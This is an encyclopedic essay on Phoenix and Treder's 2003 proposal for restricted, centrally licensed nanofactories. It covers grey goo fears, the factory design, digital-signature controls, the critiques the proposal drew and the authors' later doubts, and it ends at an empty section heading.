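# "Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology" by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder (2003)

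## What is the paper, and what danger was it meant to remove?

*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003) is a short policy paper by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, the founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a non-profit in New York. It deals with machinery that would make products, including more such machinery, by putting molecules together one at a time. Nobody had built this technology in 2003, and nobody has built it since. Much of the fear of it centred on microscopic robots that would copy themselves and escape. Phoenix and Treder answered that a closed factory about the size of a microwave oven could do the manufacturing without such robots. They argued that people everywhere could own one if it made only designs approved as safe.

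This is partly a claim about engineering and partly one about politics. The political claim is that distributing the factories widely would itself make the world safer, because people who can get cheap goods legally have less reason to build an uncontrolled factory in secret.

### Molecular manufacturing

An ordinary workshop cuts, casts or grinds a lump of material into shape. Chemists work at a much finer scale, but they mostly mix huge numbers of molecules and rely on chance collisions to bring the right ones together. In molecular manufacturing, a tiny computer-controlled arm would instead carry each reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece and hold it there until a bond formed. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 lecture that nothing in physics forbids arranging matter atom by atom. Eric Drexler developed the idea in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986),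 and then in a technical one, *Nanosystems* (1992).

Living cells already build with molecular machines, and the law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, called this a kind of "existence proof". It is a partial proof at best, because cells build with protein and other biological materials, whereas Drexler wanted machines that could build in diamond. IBM's researchers had used the tip of a microscope to spell out the company's logo in xenon atoms, but this was far from building a machine. Reynolds, though an enthusiast, wrote in 2003 that the technology "barely exists".

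Phoenix and Treder therefore took their figures for the technology's powers from design calculations, most of them Drexler's. They described diamond structures 100 times as strong as steel, computers smaller than a bacterium, and a tabletop factory that could copy itself in an hour. In a companion paper from the same month, *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, Treder (2003) conceded that several prominent scientists thought such self-copying machines were impossible, or so difficult that nobody would ever build them.

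By 2003 the word "nanotechnology" also covered products already on sale, such as sunscreens containing very fine mineral particles. Manufacturers make these particles in bulk by fairly ordinary means. The particles may harm people's health, which Treder counted among the risks, but they cannot manufacture anything. Reynolds told a meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency that serious ethical or regulatory issues appeared only with "true Molecular Nanotechnology", according to the Foresight Institute's *Reynolds on EPA nanotech meeting*. That is too dismissive of the health question, but molecular nanotechnology was the technology that worried Phoenix and Treder.

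### Drexler's warning

In Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the basic tool of molecular manufacturing was the assembler, a robot about the size of a bacterium that would build things molecule by molecule. An assembler with a tape of instructions, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer could build a copy of itself. Drexler estimated how long this would take in a passage that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). He put the parts at under 150 million atoms but assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms a second, the robot would finish its copy in a thousand seconds, or about a quarter of an hour, which is about as fast as some bacteria divide.

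The danger is that each copy also makes copies, so one robot becomes 2ⁿ after *n* rounds. Ten hours is enough time for 36 rounds, which would turn one robot into about 69 billion. If each robot consists of a billion carbon atoms, the population would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and more than the Earth before the end of the second day.

The doubling could never get that far in Drexler's example, because his robot floats in a bottle of chemicals and the copying stops when they run out. To threaten anyone, the robot would have to survive outdoors and feed on what it finds there, which means living things. Drexler took up that possibility in chapter 11, where he warned of tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario came to be called "grey goo", although Drexler remarked that the robots need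 be neither grey nor gooey. Freitas and Merkle consider "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment, a more accurate term.

Drexler concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", but not that people should leave the technology alone. Reynolds recounts that Drexler at first kept silent about his ideas for fear of where they might lead, but spoke up once he saw that other people would have the same ideas. One safeguard he considered was an "active shield", a sort of immune system for the biosphere made of defensive machines. Another was a "limited assembler system", which would build only approved products. In *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a later book, Drexler and his co-authors specified that these limited assemblers could not copy themselves. Phoenix and Treder's restricted nanofactory descends from the limited assembler, but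 they were willing to let the factory duplicate itself.

### Alarm, and what to do about it

For more than a decade this was a worry for specialists. Then, in April 2000, *Wired* magazine printed *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 20,000-word essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The journalist John Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet", since people in Joy's position seldom asked the industry to stop. Joy (2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb goes off only once, but "one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, whereas individuals or small groups might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He expected the breakthrough needed to build assemblers within about 20 years.

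Joy thought Drexler's shield was as dangerous as the thing it guarded against, because it might attack the biosphere as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", in which researchers would give up the most dangerous lines of work. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, but admitted that checking compliance would take inspections on a scale never tried before. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were coming anyway, and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama sided with Joy and joined the call for a moratorium, according to a paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, about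 a swarm of self-copying machines that escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert, brought the idea to a far larger public in late 2002.

Reynolds released the first version of his survey of the policy choices, *Forward to the Future*, in the same season, on 20 November 2002. Phoenix and Treder cite this version, which Reynolds expanded into a longer article in 2003. He was not a neutral observer, since he sat on the board of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology (UPI, *Nano research should study consequences*, 2002). The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, had commissioned the study (Semiconductor Digest, *Nano should regulate itself before the government does, report says*).

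He examined three courses in detail.

Reynolds thought a ban would fail for several reasons. A narrow ban on building assemblers would leave nearly all the preparatory research legal, so only the last steps would have to be done in secret. A broad ban would also cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would have little to look for, since the main research tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often made themselves. Above all, a ban would have to be perfect. If it stopped 99.999% of the work but missed a few projects in rogue states, those states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology and everyone else would lack a defence.

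The model for confining nanotechnology to the military was the American law on atomic energy, under which some information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Reynolds retold the story of a physicist who wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953 to ask for a safe in which to lock weapons calculations he had done on his own. He no longer had a security clearance, so it was illegal for him to possess his own results. Reynolds expected such a regime to work even worse for nanotechnology, where experiments are cheaper and more people have the knowledge. It would also give the Pentagon control of any medical benefits.

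He preferred light regulation of civilian research, citing biotechnology as an example. In the 1970s, biologists paused their riskiest gene-splicing experiments and met to agree on precautions. Those precautions became official rules for publicly funded work, and private companies often followed them voluntarily. The feared epidemics never happened, and an industry developed.

Leaving the field entirely alone was a fourth possibility, which Reynolds set aside as politically unlikely.

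A draft of light regulation already existed in the Foresight Guidelines, a set of voluntary rules for developers. Work on them began in February 1999 at a workshop in Monterey, California, whose participants included Drexler, Merkle and Reynolds. The version the Foresight Institute published in 2000 forbids any artificial replicator that could copy itself in a natural environment. It suggests several ways to prevent this: a device might depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, copy itself only while it receives a broadcast signal, or carry its blueprint in encrypted form so that any copying error turns the instructions into nonsense. Under the Guidelines, anyone might have the technology's products, unless those products threatened global security, but only responsible parties who had accepted the rules should get the technology for developing more.

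Both Reynolds and the Guidelines warned that overly strict rules would drive research underground. The warning is plausible, but it rests on analogy, since no such research existed at the time. Reynolds conceded that inspectors could detect a mature programme by its equipment, and replied only that a ban would come too late by then. His argument that a handful of evaders could ruin a ban also counts against the voluntary code he preferred, because they could ruin that too.

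Phoenix and Treder agreed with Reynolds that some restriction was necessary and that too much would increase "the incentive for covert development". But they objected that he had placed the options on a single scale from a total ban to no control. They wanted to treat control of the manufacturing machinery and control of its products as separate questions. The Guidelines had come close to this, but Phoenix and Treder went further and proposed giving the public the machinery itself, in a form that would build only approved designs. They thought a second, independent development project would be far easier and far more dangerous than the first, so the owners of the first factory had to share it widely enough that few people would want to start another.

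Treder's companion paper shows how hard this plan would be to carry out. He argued that a permanent worldwide ban could not work, because the component technologies had many legitimate uses and no military power would risk letting a rival develop advanced nanotechnology first. He recommended "one—and only one—development program" instead, but the same rivalry would seem to defeat that as well.

### The authors and their list of dangers

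Phoenix and Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002, weeks before the paper appeared. In its founding announcement, CRN introduced Treder, its president, as a businessman who had managed technology and communications companies. Phoenix, the director of research, was an inventor and entrepreneur who had published on nanomedicine and nanomanufacturing. Phoenix described CRN's role as mainly educational. By June 2004 he had co-written a journal article with Drexler about runaway replicators, which the Foresight Institute announced in *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004).

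CRN put *Safe Utilization* on its website in January 2003. KurzweilAI.net, which had also carried Kurzweil's reply to Joy, published an edited version on 28 January. CRN revised the paper in December 2003, changing some of its wording, and kept that version on its site.

That text describes grey goo as a hazard "now considered unlikely, but still possible". Reynolds went further, judging it virtually impossible by accident and hard to bring about even on purpose. Phoenix and Treder kept one version on their list of dangers, in which a saboteur might release a hard-to-detect robot that copies itself using material from its surroundings. Even so, they called grey goo "a feeble weapon" compared with others that could be designed with this technology.

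Phoenix and Treder devoted much of their account of the risks to those other weapons. They named powerful aerospace weapons, microscopic devices for killing people, and vast surveillance networks. They also worried that very small products could be used to spy on people undetected, or could get lost and accumulate as "nano-litter". A group that could manufacture anything it wanted might rule the world, or do enormous damage trying. Governments that saw this coming might start an unstable arms race. Cheap manufacturing everywhere could also disrupt the economy, and they mentioned predictions that money would become obsolete.

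A tabletop factory with a lock on it would help with some of these dangers more than others. It helps most with grey goo, since a machine that cannot work outside its box cannot spread. It protects against weapons and spying devices only to the extent that someone rejects the dangerous designs and the lock holds. The arms race is harder to prevent this way, because a government that builds its own factory can leave the lock off. Approved goods could also put people out of work as easily as unapproved ones. Phoenix and Treder accepted that existing commercial and military interests would need further regulation, and left the details to later papers.

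## How would the factory work, and why could it not run wild?

Phoenix and Treder wanted stationary machinery to do the chemistry of Drexler's free-floating assemblers. They took the idea of a molecular factory from Drexler's *Nanosystems*. The devices that place the molecules, which they called fabricators, would be fastened inside a box about the size of a microwave oven and drop their output onto tiny conveyor belts. Larger machinery in the same box would join the parts into a product, which could be another factory.

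A fabricator of this kind runs on the factory's power grid. It cannot move and does not need to, because the factory brings the parts together. Phoenix and Treder considered this more efficient, since a free robot would have to find its way around whatever it was building. They also concluded that fastened fabricators have "no chance of functioning independently". The whole factory is controlled through one interface, and they proposed putting the restrictions there.

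Phoenix and Treder cover the mechanism in a few paragraphs. Phoenix worked it out in detail later in 2003, in the 84-page study *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*.

### From molecules to a finished product

In the study, each fabricator is about 200 nanometres across, a few hundred times narrower than a human hair. It takes in small molecules dissolved in a fluid and bonds them one after another into a cube about its own size. A solid diamond cube of that size contains 1.4 billion atoms, while a hollow one has room for some 8,000 small parts, enough for a set of motors or a piece of a computer. Phoenix assumed that making one cube would take three hours. He called this figure "plausible, though not defensible" because nobody had designed the fabricator in detail.

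Convergent assembly then joins the cubes into a product. Small cranes press eight cubes together to make one that is twice as wide, larger cranes do the same with eight of those, and so on. Nineteen rounds of doubling take the width from 200 nanometres to 10.5 centimetres. The joining needs no chemistry, because the faces carry tiny ridges that lock when they touch. The product leaves through a sliding seal into a balloon, which keeps air and dirt out of the factory. The product can then unfold, so the factory could build a copy of itself even though it takes up about 300 times the volume of a single product. The copy would come out squashed flat, in several batches.

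Background radiation would break some of the fabricators, so Phoenix arranged them in groups of nine, of which only eight have to work. Several thousand fabricators and a small computer form a module, and the factory contains about 18 trillion modules. That comes to roughly 144 quadrillion working fabricators.

The complete machine would measure about a metre by a metre by half a metre and weigh 10 kilograms or less without its coolant. It would make 4 kilograms of product in three hours, drawing about 200 kilowatts, as much as a hundred electric kettles, and using nearly two litres of icy coolant every second. Phoenix thought it could suit a home if it ran more slowly.

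### Why the machinery has to copy itself

Even if copying is the frightening part, fabricators have to make more fabricators, because one makes almost nothing and no ordinary factory could build enough of them. In their 2004 article, Phoenix and Drexler put one fabricator's output at about a nanogram a year. A kilogram is a trillion nanograms, so making a kilogram a year takes about a trillion fabricators. Starting from one, 40 doublings are enough to reach a trillion.

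*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* follows this route. The first fabricator helps build a machine with twice its capacity, which builds the next one, and so on for about 60 machines in all. Phoenix calculated that the sequence would take about 40 days if every design worked the first time. That is very unlikely, but he wanted to show that the step from the first fabricator to a working factory could be quick.

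A finished factory can also copy itself. Phoenix's design takes longer to do this than the one-hour factory of the January paper. His detailed calculation gives three or four cycles of three hours each, his overview gives fifteen hours, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports twelve. Even if every factory took a whole day to copy itself, one factory would become 1,024 after ten days, about a million after twenty, and about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) after thirty. Phoenix also gave the figure of a billion in a month in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), on the condition that the factories got the feedstock they needed.

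This is a demanding condition, and so is the supply of power. Phoenix estimated that a one-gigawatt power station could support the production of about 12,000 factories a day. On the thirtieth day of doubling, the owners would need to add about 537 million factories, which would take about 45,000 such power stations. Long before then, growth would slow to the rate at which people could supply electricity and chemicals. Phoenix still thought that a few months might be enough to equip the world's population if the feedstock was easy to make.

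### Objections to the design

In September 2004 a blogger who writes as selenite0 accepted that the basic design could work but disputed that the factory could copy itself so quickly. Phoenix replied in a comment that the coolant would circulate through "a rather large cooling plant" and admitted that he had not calculated the plant's mass. Selenite0 then pointed out that a new factory is useless without its power supply and cooling plant, so the copying time should include the time needed to build them. The extra equipment would delay any plan to equip the world in a few months, but it also makes the factory even less likely to spread by itself.

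The two also disagreed about faults. Phoenix argued that a routine mechanical fault could happen only if chemical bonds broke under little strain, which he thought "vanishingly unlikely", or if the design had a flaw, which engineers could find and fix. Selenite0 replied that a reliable machine has to cope with errors because nobody can prevent them all, and expected contaminated feedstock, stray reactive molecules and broken fragments to get into the machinery. Phoenix's argument accounts for wear better than for contamination, because his study provides spare fabricators but also requires a working space with no stray reactive molecules.

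Other objections were less serious. Selenite0 calculated that moving the blocks through the factory would take 23 minutes, not the few seconds Phoenix had allowed, but both are short compared with a three-hour cycle. Outside vibration would not disturb the fabricators, which are too small to respond to it, though selenite0 maintained that it would shake some of the larger assembly stages.

The largest gap was the fabricator, which the study takes for granted. *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, by Treder, reports Phoenix's claim that everything else was within reach of existing engineering. Philip Moriarty, a nanoscientist at the University of Nottingham, doubted that anyone could separate the fabricator from the rest so neatly. At Phoenix's request, he wrote an eight-page critique, published on the blog Soft Machines, of a scheme by Freitas for the first steps of building diamond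 mechanically. The correspondence that followed ran to 56 pages. In the comments on Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Moriarty objected that Phoenix could not put the chemistry in a "black box" and assume that the same design would work for other materials. He pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated even the most basic tool, a reactive molecule that pulls one hydrogen atom off a surface, and added that a single success would not "open the flood gates".

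Moriarty was most doubtful about large objects made of arbitrary materials. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he credited Drexler with a "careful and clever" choice of system in *Nanosystems*. Phoenix's factory needs little besides carbon and hydrogen, so it avoids part of Moriarty's criticism, but the chemistry might still not be reliable enough.

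Researchers have since made the basic tool work. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier demonstration of the hydrogen step and reports adding carbon. The team, at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, includes Freitas and Merkle. Their reactive molecules stand upright on a flat surface. The researchers lower a silicon chip towards one molecule until a bond forms, then pull the chip away with two carbon atoms attached. Depending on the step, this succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts, at four degrees above absolute zero. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms.

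The same company has also removed atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) began with a tool that was hard to control on bare silicon. It left carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in the other attempts it often pulled out a silicon atom. They then built a tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom instead of a germanium atom at its centre. This tool pulled out silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the higher temperature of 77 kelvin.

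This is progress on the step that Phoenix had to assume, but a factory would need far more. His study estimates that a fabricator unable to check its own work could tolerate less than one error in 25 million operations, and perhaps only one in a billion. The Ottawa researchers inspect the surface after each attempt, which is practical for 18 atoms but not for 1.4 billion.

### Keeping the instructions outside

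Phoenix's route to the factory starts from a fabricator that can already build a copy of itself. His main example is an assembler that Merkle designed in 1999, which floats in a liquid. The route might therefore begin with something close to the free-floating robot that the factory was meant to replace.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle describe a different way to make such a robot safe, which they call the broadcast architecture. The assembler carries no plans. Instead, a central computer sends out one instruction at a time, for instance as pulses of pressure in the liquid, and every assembler carries it out on arrival. Living cells do something similar when the nucleus sends chemical messages to the millions of ribosomes that build proteins. Without stored plans and most of the machinery for reading them, the assembler is smaller and simpler. It also can't do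 anything useful once the signal stops, which is why Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe".

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also restricts the assembler's source of carbon to simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so that the assembler could not use living things as raw material.

Merkle's assembler and Phoenix's fabricator are safe for similar reasons. Each lacks something it would need to operate outdoors. The fabricator lacks more, since it cannot move and has no power source of its own. Phoenix's factory also broadcasts a product's design from a central computer, although each module has a computer that stores and interprets part of that design. Neither arrangement would stop an engineer from adding the missing parts.

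### Building with blocks

That engineer might not even need a laboratory if the factory would build whatever he drew. Phoenix and Treder therefore proposed limiting most product designers to combining blocks of a billion atoms, 1,000 along each side, rather than placing individual atoms. Diamond contains about 176 billion atoms per cubic micron, so a diamond block of this kind would be about 0.18 microns wide, several times smaller than a bacterium.

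A block could contain a tiny motor or a computer, so designers could still make almost anything from robots to cars. But the blocks would be too big to handle single molecules or take part in the chemistry of living things. Phoenix and Treder argued that nobody could combine blocks into a new kind of nanofactory as long as no block contained machinery for placing molecules.

The version of the paper on KurzweilAI.net adds that the blocks need featureless surfaces. Even a large block can have a groove or reactive patch a few atoms wide, which might grip a molecule. Someone who could arrange several such faces might improvise a molecule-placing tool out of permitted blocks. Real blocks could hardly be completely featureless, since those in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* have ridges for joining and connections for power and fluid. The rule would work if every block had standard faces that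 designers could not change.

The size limit alone would not keep an assembler from fitting inside a block. Merkle estimated that his whole assembler would contain about half a billion atoms, which is half of what one block may hold. The protection depends on enforcing the ban on molecule-placing machinery inside the blocks.

### Accident and misuse

The claim that the factory could not accidentally start copying itself across the countryside is easy to confuse with the claim that nobody could make it build something dangerous. Phoenix and Treder combined the two when they wrote that there would be no risk of grey goo, unapproved weapons or unrestricted factories "as long as the restrictions work as planned".

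The design supports the first claim well, even without the restrictions. A fabricator that broke loose would have no power, feedstock or instructions. A whole factory would need 200 kilowatts of power and a supply of refined chemicals. These reasons would hold even if Phoenix's figures were badly wrong, because they depend on what the designers leave out, not on how well the machinery performs. Phoenix told GiveWell that grey goo would take several difficult inventions and serve no practical purpose, though he thought someone would probably try to make it eventually.

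The design provides almost no support for the second claim, because a factory with its fabricators fastened down could still make a weapon, or a robot that copies itself outdoors. As Treder put it, "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." Copying makes this worse, since a factory that accepts any design could copy itself just as quickly as a restricted one. The building-block rule would help only while the factory rejects designs that break the rule.

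## Who would decide what the factory may build, and would the restrictions hold?

To prevent misuse, Phoenix and Treder proposed locking the factory so that it would build only approved products, which requires somebody to decide what to approve. They planned to control the machinery and its products separately because most products cannot manufacture anything. A car built by a nanofactory, for example, could no more turn into grey goo than a steel car could. An inspector can therefore judge each product on its own merits.

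They therefore proposed a strict rule that no factory may build an unapproved design, and a range of milder rules for the products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration and Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, already do this milder kind of oversight. Governments would no longer have to decide who may own a factory, only which designs to approve. Phoenix and Treder expected most of these decisions to be "low-stakes". That seems right for cars and furniture, but a few would be as serious as any decision about who may own a factory. If a reviewer approved a product with hidden machinery for placing molecules, the effect would be the same as releasing an unlocked factory.

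### How the lock would work

The simplest restriction is for the manufacturer to store a limited number of safe designs in the factory and provide no way to add others. Phoenix and Treder considered this fairly reliable but not very useful, since owners could never build a new invention. The owner would also have physical possession of the list, and someone might take the factory apart and find a way to reprogram it.

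Phoenix and Treder preferred to keep the designs in a central library. The factory would need permission from a central controller before each job and would report its condition to the controller. In the strictest version, it would need a continuous connection and would permanently disable itself if anyone cut the line. The controller's operators would learn of a break-in as it happened, and Phoenix and Treder expected a failed attempt to lead to "immediate arrest". If the operators found a flaw in one model, they could remotely switch off every factory of that model. With a physical cable, they would also know where each factory was and could apply local law to its products.

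Each design from the library would carry a digital signature, and the factory would build nothing without one. In a typical signature system, the library's operators use a secret key to compute a code from the design file. Every factory contains a matching public key that can check such codes but cannot produce them. Changing even one block in the design makes the check fail. To build an unapproved design, an owner would have to steal the secret key or tamper with the machinery that does the checking.

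Suppose an engineer in Nairobi designs a folding electric wheelchair. Her design program offers standard blocks, some with motors or computers inside. Anyone, even a child, may design toys and simple robots this way, but a more powerful product requires an engineering certificate, which she has. The program checks the size of the blocks and the chair's strength, stored energy and computing power. She can then build prototypes in her own factory, but nobody else can build the chair yet.

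When the engineer is satisfied with her design, she submits it for approval. Phoenix and Treder thought automated checks would be enough for many simple products, but a wheelchair carries a person, so human reviewers would probably assess it much as they do today. The engineer decides whether to charge for the design or give it away. Governments can ban its manufacture on their territory. The operators then sign the file and add it to a global catalogue.

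A man in Lima orders the chair. His factory sends a request, and the controller confirms that he has paid and that Peru allows the design. The factory receives the signed file, checks the signature, and finishes the chair some hours later. Other designs would carry other conditions. A surgical tool, for instance, might need a doctor's request. If the engineer had wanted the chair to mix medicines for its rider, she would have faced close supervision from the first draft, because Phoenix and Treder wanted careful control of any product that manipulates chemicals.

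The automated checks can measure what a design contains much better than what it is for, since a small drone that delivers medicine might consist of the same blocks as one that delivers poison. Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that approval would depend partly on "human institutions", but did not name the body that would run the library and hold its secret key.

### Why everyone should have one

Phoenix and Treder wanted the factories released widely, even though restrictions are easier to enforce on ten factories than on a billion. Their reasons were partly humanitarian and partly about security. They thought that withholding the technology would create pent-up demand and "virtually guarantee an uncontrollable black market".

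Phoenix (2002) had set out the reasoning a month earlier in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*. People who could not get a legal factory would look for an illegal one, which would presumably have no lock. Smugglers would need to bring in only one small machine, because it could build a larger one that could make thousands of copies. Governments and companies would therefore do better to supply everyone with a legal factory as capable as they could safely make it. Phoenix wanted some products to carry no tax or royalty, since any added cost would encourage people to turn to illegal factories.

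The other danger was a rival project. Phoenix and Treder said that a second project would be much easier than the first, but did not explain why. The likely reasons are that everyone would know the machine could work and that research tools would have improved in the meantime. The second project would be more dangerous because its owners might not install a lock.

This is a good argument about people who want cheap goods, but a much weaker one about people who want something the legal factory would never make. An army or a terrorist group has the same reason to build an unlocked factory whether or not its neighbours own locked ones. Phoenix's point about smuggling also counts against the plan, because an unlocked factory, if anyone built one, would be just as hard to stop at a border. He also worried that volunteer designers would lose patience with the approval process and build illicit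 factories, so he proposed using their training to create "a culture of responsibility".

### Could anyone break it?

Phoenix and Treder wrote that technologies already used in smart cards and digital mobile phones could make the control structure "virtually unbreakable". They expected the same techniques to appear soon in digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on films and music.

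The copy protection on DVDs is a discouraging precedent. Film studios had trouble securing their discs because customers owned the players, and every player had to contain the means to unlock a disc. More than three years before the paper appeared, programmers released DeCSS, a program that anyone could download to remove the encryption from commercial DVDs. The owner of a nanofactory would also have the machine at home and plenty of time to study it.

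Unlike a DVD player, the nanofactory could alert someone if its owner opened it, so it would be better defended. But a failure would be much worse. Phoenix and Treder recognised that anyone who got round the lock could build an unrestricted factory and distribute copies, so a single breach might be enough to defeat the restrictions. The operators could not switch off the copies, because whoever built them would leave out the shutdown mechanism.

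The more people own factories, the more likely it is that someone will break the lock. Suppose a billion people own one, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the lock in a given year. If the chances are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person succeeds. Reducing that to below 1% would require each owner's chance to be less than about one in 100 billion. The real chances would not be independent, because a method that works on one factory should work on every factory of the same model. Nobody knows the actual risk, but a lock that is only "virtually" unbreakable may not be good enough if every home has a factory.

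Requiring a continuous network connection could undermine the emergency aid that Phoenix and Treder hoped the factories would provide. An earthquake that cut the network would permanently disable every nearby factory with this requirement. The threat of arrest works only where the police cooperate, and a government that wanted an unlocked factory would be unlikely to arrest its own engineers. Attackers could also bribe someone who held the library's secret key instead of tampering with the factories.

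Jamais Cascio, a writer and member of CRN's task force, put a related objection to CRN in the interview *Revolution in a Box* (Cascio, 2006). He argued from experience with copy protection, which stops ordinary people from copying a film for a friend or making a backup but does little to stop pirates who sell thousands of copies on the street. He expected central control of nanofactories to be "only marginally-effective, at best", driving the worst activity underground and keeping everyone else from doing useful and mostly harmless things.

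CRN replied that it was "premature to dismiss all top-down regulation as ineffective". It agreed that regulation would deprive people of many opportunities, but it would not rule out every restriction because a nanofactory could do so many kinds of harm. It wanted some combination of central rules and less formal methods. This is reasonable, but it leaves Cascio's main point unanswered, because CRN gave no reason to think that a lock would stop a determined attacker. A better reply might have been that a lock can be worth having even if it eventually fails, because a delay of some years would give people time to prepare defences. Copy protection has often helped publishers by delaying copying. The delay would have to be long enough to prepare those defences, though, and neither side estimated how long it would last.

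### Who would run the system?

Phoenix began thinking about the operators before the paper appeared. An early post on the Foresight Institute's *Administering Nanotechnology* page is signed only "Chris" but is almost certainly his. It builds on the writer Jane Jacobs's distinction between two systems of ethics. Guardians, such as armies and governments, protect what people have and may use force to do it. Commercial groups trade, and depend on honesty and efficiency. The post adds a third group, "librarians", who give information away because copying it costs almost nothing. Phoenix later called them information groups and gave the example of a programmer who stays up until 2:30 a.m. to improve someone else's free software.

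Phoenix proposed an organisation with a branch for each of the three systems. Each branch would work out its own answer to a policy question before negotiating with the other two. They would aim for enough regulation to provide reasonable safety, but not so much that it encouraged a black market or independent development. He wanted all three involved because he expected any group left out to try to sabotage the process. The branches would also make up for one another's weaknesses. For instance, companies have no obligation to people who cannot pay, and information groups tend to want everything to be free, including other people's secrets.

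In his December 2002 article, Phoenix compared the tabletop factory to the Internet, which began as a government project and grew with the help of companies and volunteers. Governments would regulate the factories, companies would charge for their designs, and volunteers would give theirs away.

CRN developed the idea in a paper first titled *Three Systems of Ethics* and later *Three Systems of Action*, which Treder presented at a conference in Darmstadt in 2003. In the paper's summary, reproduced in the Finnish blog post *Kolme systeemiä* (2005), Phoenix and Treder concluded that commercial and information groups "cannot be trusted to take appropriate precautions in every case". They were equally doubtful that guardians or companies would distribute the technology's benefits widely enough.

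CRN used the paper to call for global administration of molecular nanotechnology, in an announcement that Nanotechnology Now carried in October 2003. Treder wrote in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT* that an international body might take twenty years to create, and that the technology could arrive sooner. CRN believed that no existing body could administer it. The proposal is more specific about who should take part than about what happens when they cannot agree. The guardians would be the only branch able to use force, which would give them an advantage in a serious dispute.

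### Later doubts

Over the next few years, Phoenix and Treder became less confident about the political conditions that the lock would need. In a 2006 article in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, Treder warned that a traveller could carry a penny-sized factory across a border and use it to build larger ones, so it might be impossible to control which countries had factories. He still feared a black market if people thought the technology was unfairly shared. He also still preferred a single development programme, but he now wanted all countries to run it together, probably with a treaty organisation to administer environmental rules. He wanted the agreements in place before the technology arrived. The 2003 paper had proposed handling the risks of products piecemeal, but Treder now thought that a patchwork of fixes could make matters worse.

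In *The Need For Limits*, Phoenix (2006) admitted that many plans, including CRN's, took for granted some larger system such as the rule of law, but a group with a nanofactory might be powerful enough to make its own law. Any authority that could restrain such groups would need nearly absolute power, and he thought that keeping it from becoming corrupt might be "the biggest problem of all". One of his suggestions was a government of people who had agreed to biochemical changes that would limit some of their impulses. He conceded that both this and Drexler's active shield had problems.

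In the interview with Cascio, CRN applied these doubts to closed control in general. It said a completely closed system would probably prevent hobbyists from making grey goo if nobody in power was "insanely stupid". It did not think anyone could count on that, so even a worldwide dictatorship would not be safe. CRN also disliked a halfway arrangement in which the law banned open-source designs but people could still get bootleg factories. It thought a fully open approach would probably add little danger by comparison and would make defence easier. The restricted nanofactory differs from the halfway arrangement because volunteers could legally give away any approved design. But if someone broke the lock, bootleg factories would soon be available too.

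In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Phoenix and Treder now ranked war and dictatorship as the greatest dangers, and warned that attempts to prevent one might cause the other. They suggested creating institutions that could hold worldwide power without becoming oppressive, or making existing ones safer, but saw serious practical problems with both. They also proposed a research organisation that would develop defences and publish all its work, so that countries could protect themselves without secret military programmes.

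For civilians, Phoenix and Treder suggested machines less powerful than a nanofactory. Nanofactories would make microscopic blocks with useful functions, and people would have equipment that joined the blocks into products. Joining would take less time and energy than making the blocks, and the manufacturers could leave out dangerous functions. The 2003 plan would have put molecule-placing machinery in every home and relied on the lock to control it. A machine that only joins blocks has no such machinery to unlock, so it is much safer to give away. But its owner depends on whoever supplies the blocks, and if supplies are scarce or expensive, the black-market argument applies again. They called their suggestions preliminary and did not say whether they still wanted locked factories in private homes.

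In his 2014 conversation with GiveWell, Phoenix reversed his position on how to develop the technology. He now considered gradual public work by hobbyists and academics safer than a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project. He reasoned that public work would have no military component, society would have time to adjust, and any one country would be less likely to gain a decisive lead. He was not certain, and suggested that a group of experts first check whether the technology was too dangerous to develop openly.

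The reversal was not about the lock, which does not appear in the notes of the conversation, but open development would make the lock harder to introduce. The 2003 plan depends on the first developers installing the lock and then sharing their factories before anyone else catches up. If many groups developed the machinery in public, none of them could force the others to include a lock.

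## How did Drexler and others take up the argument?

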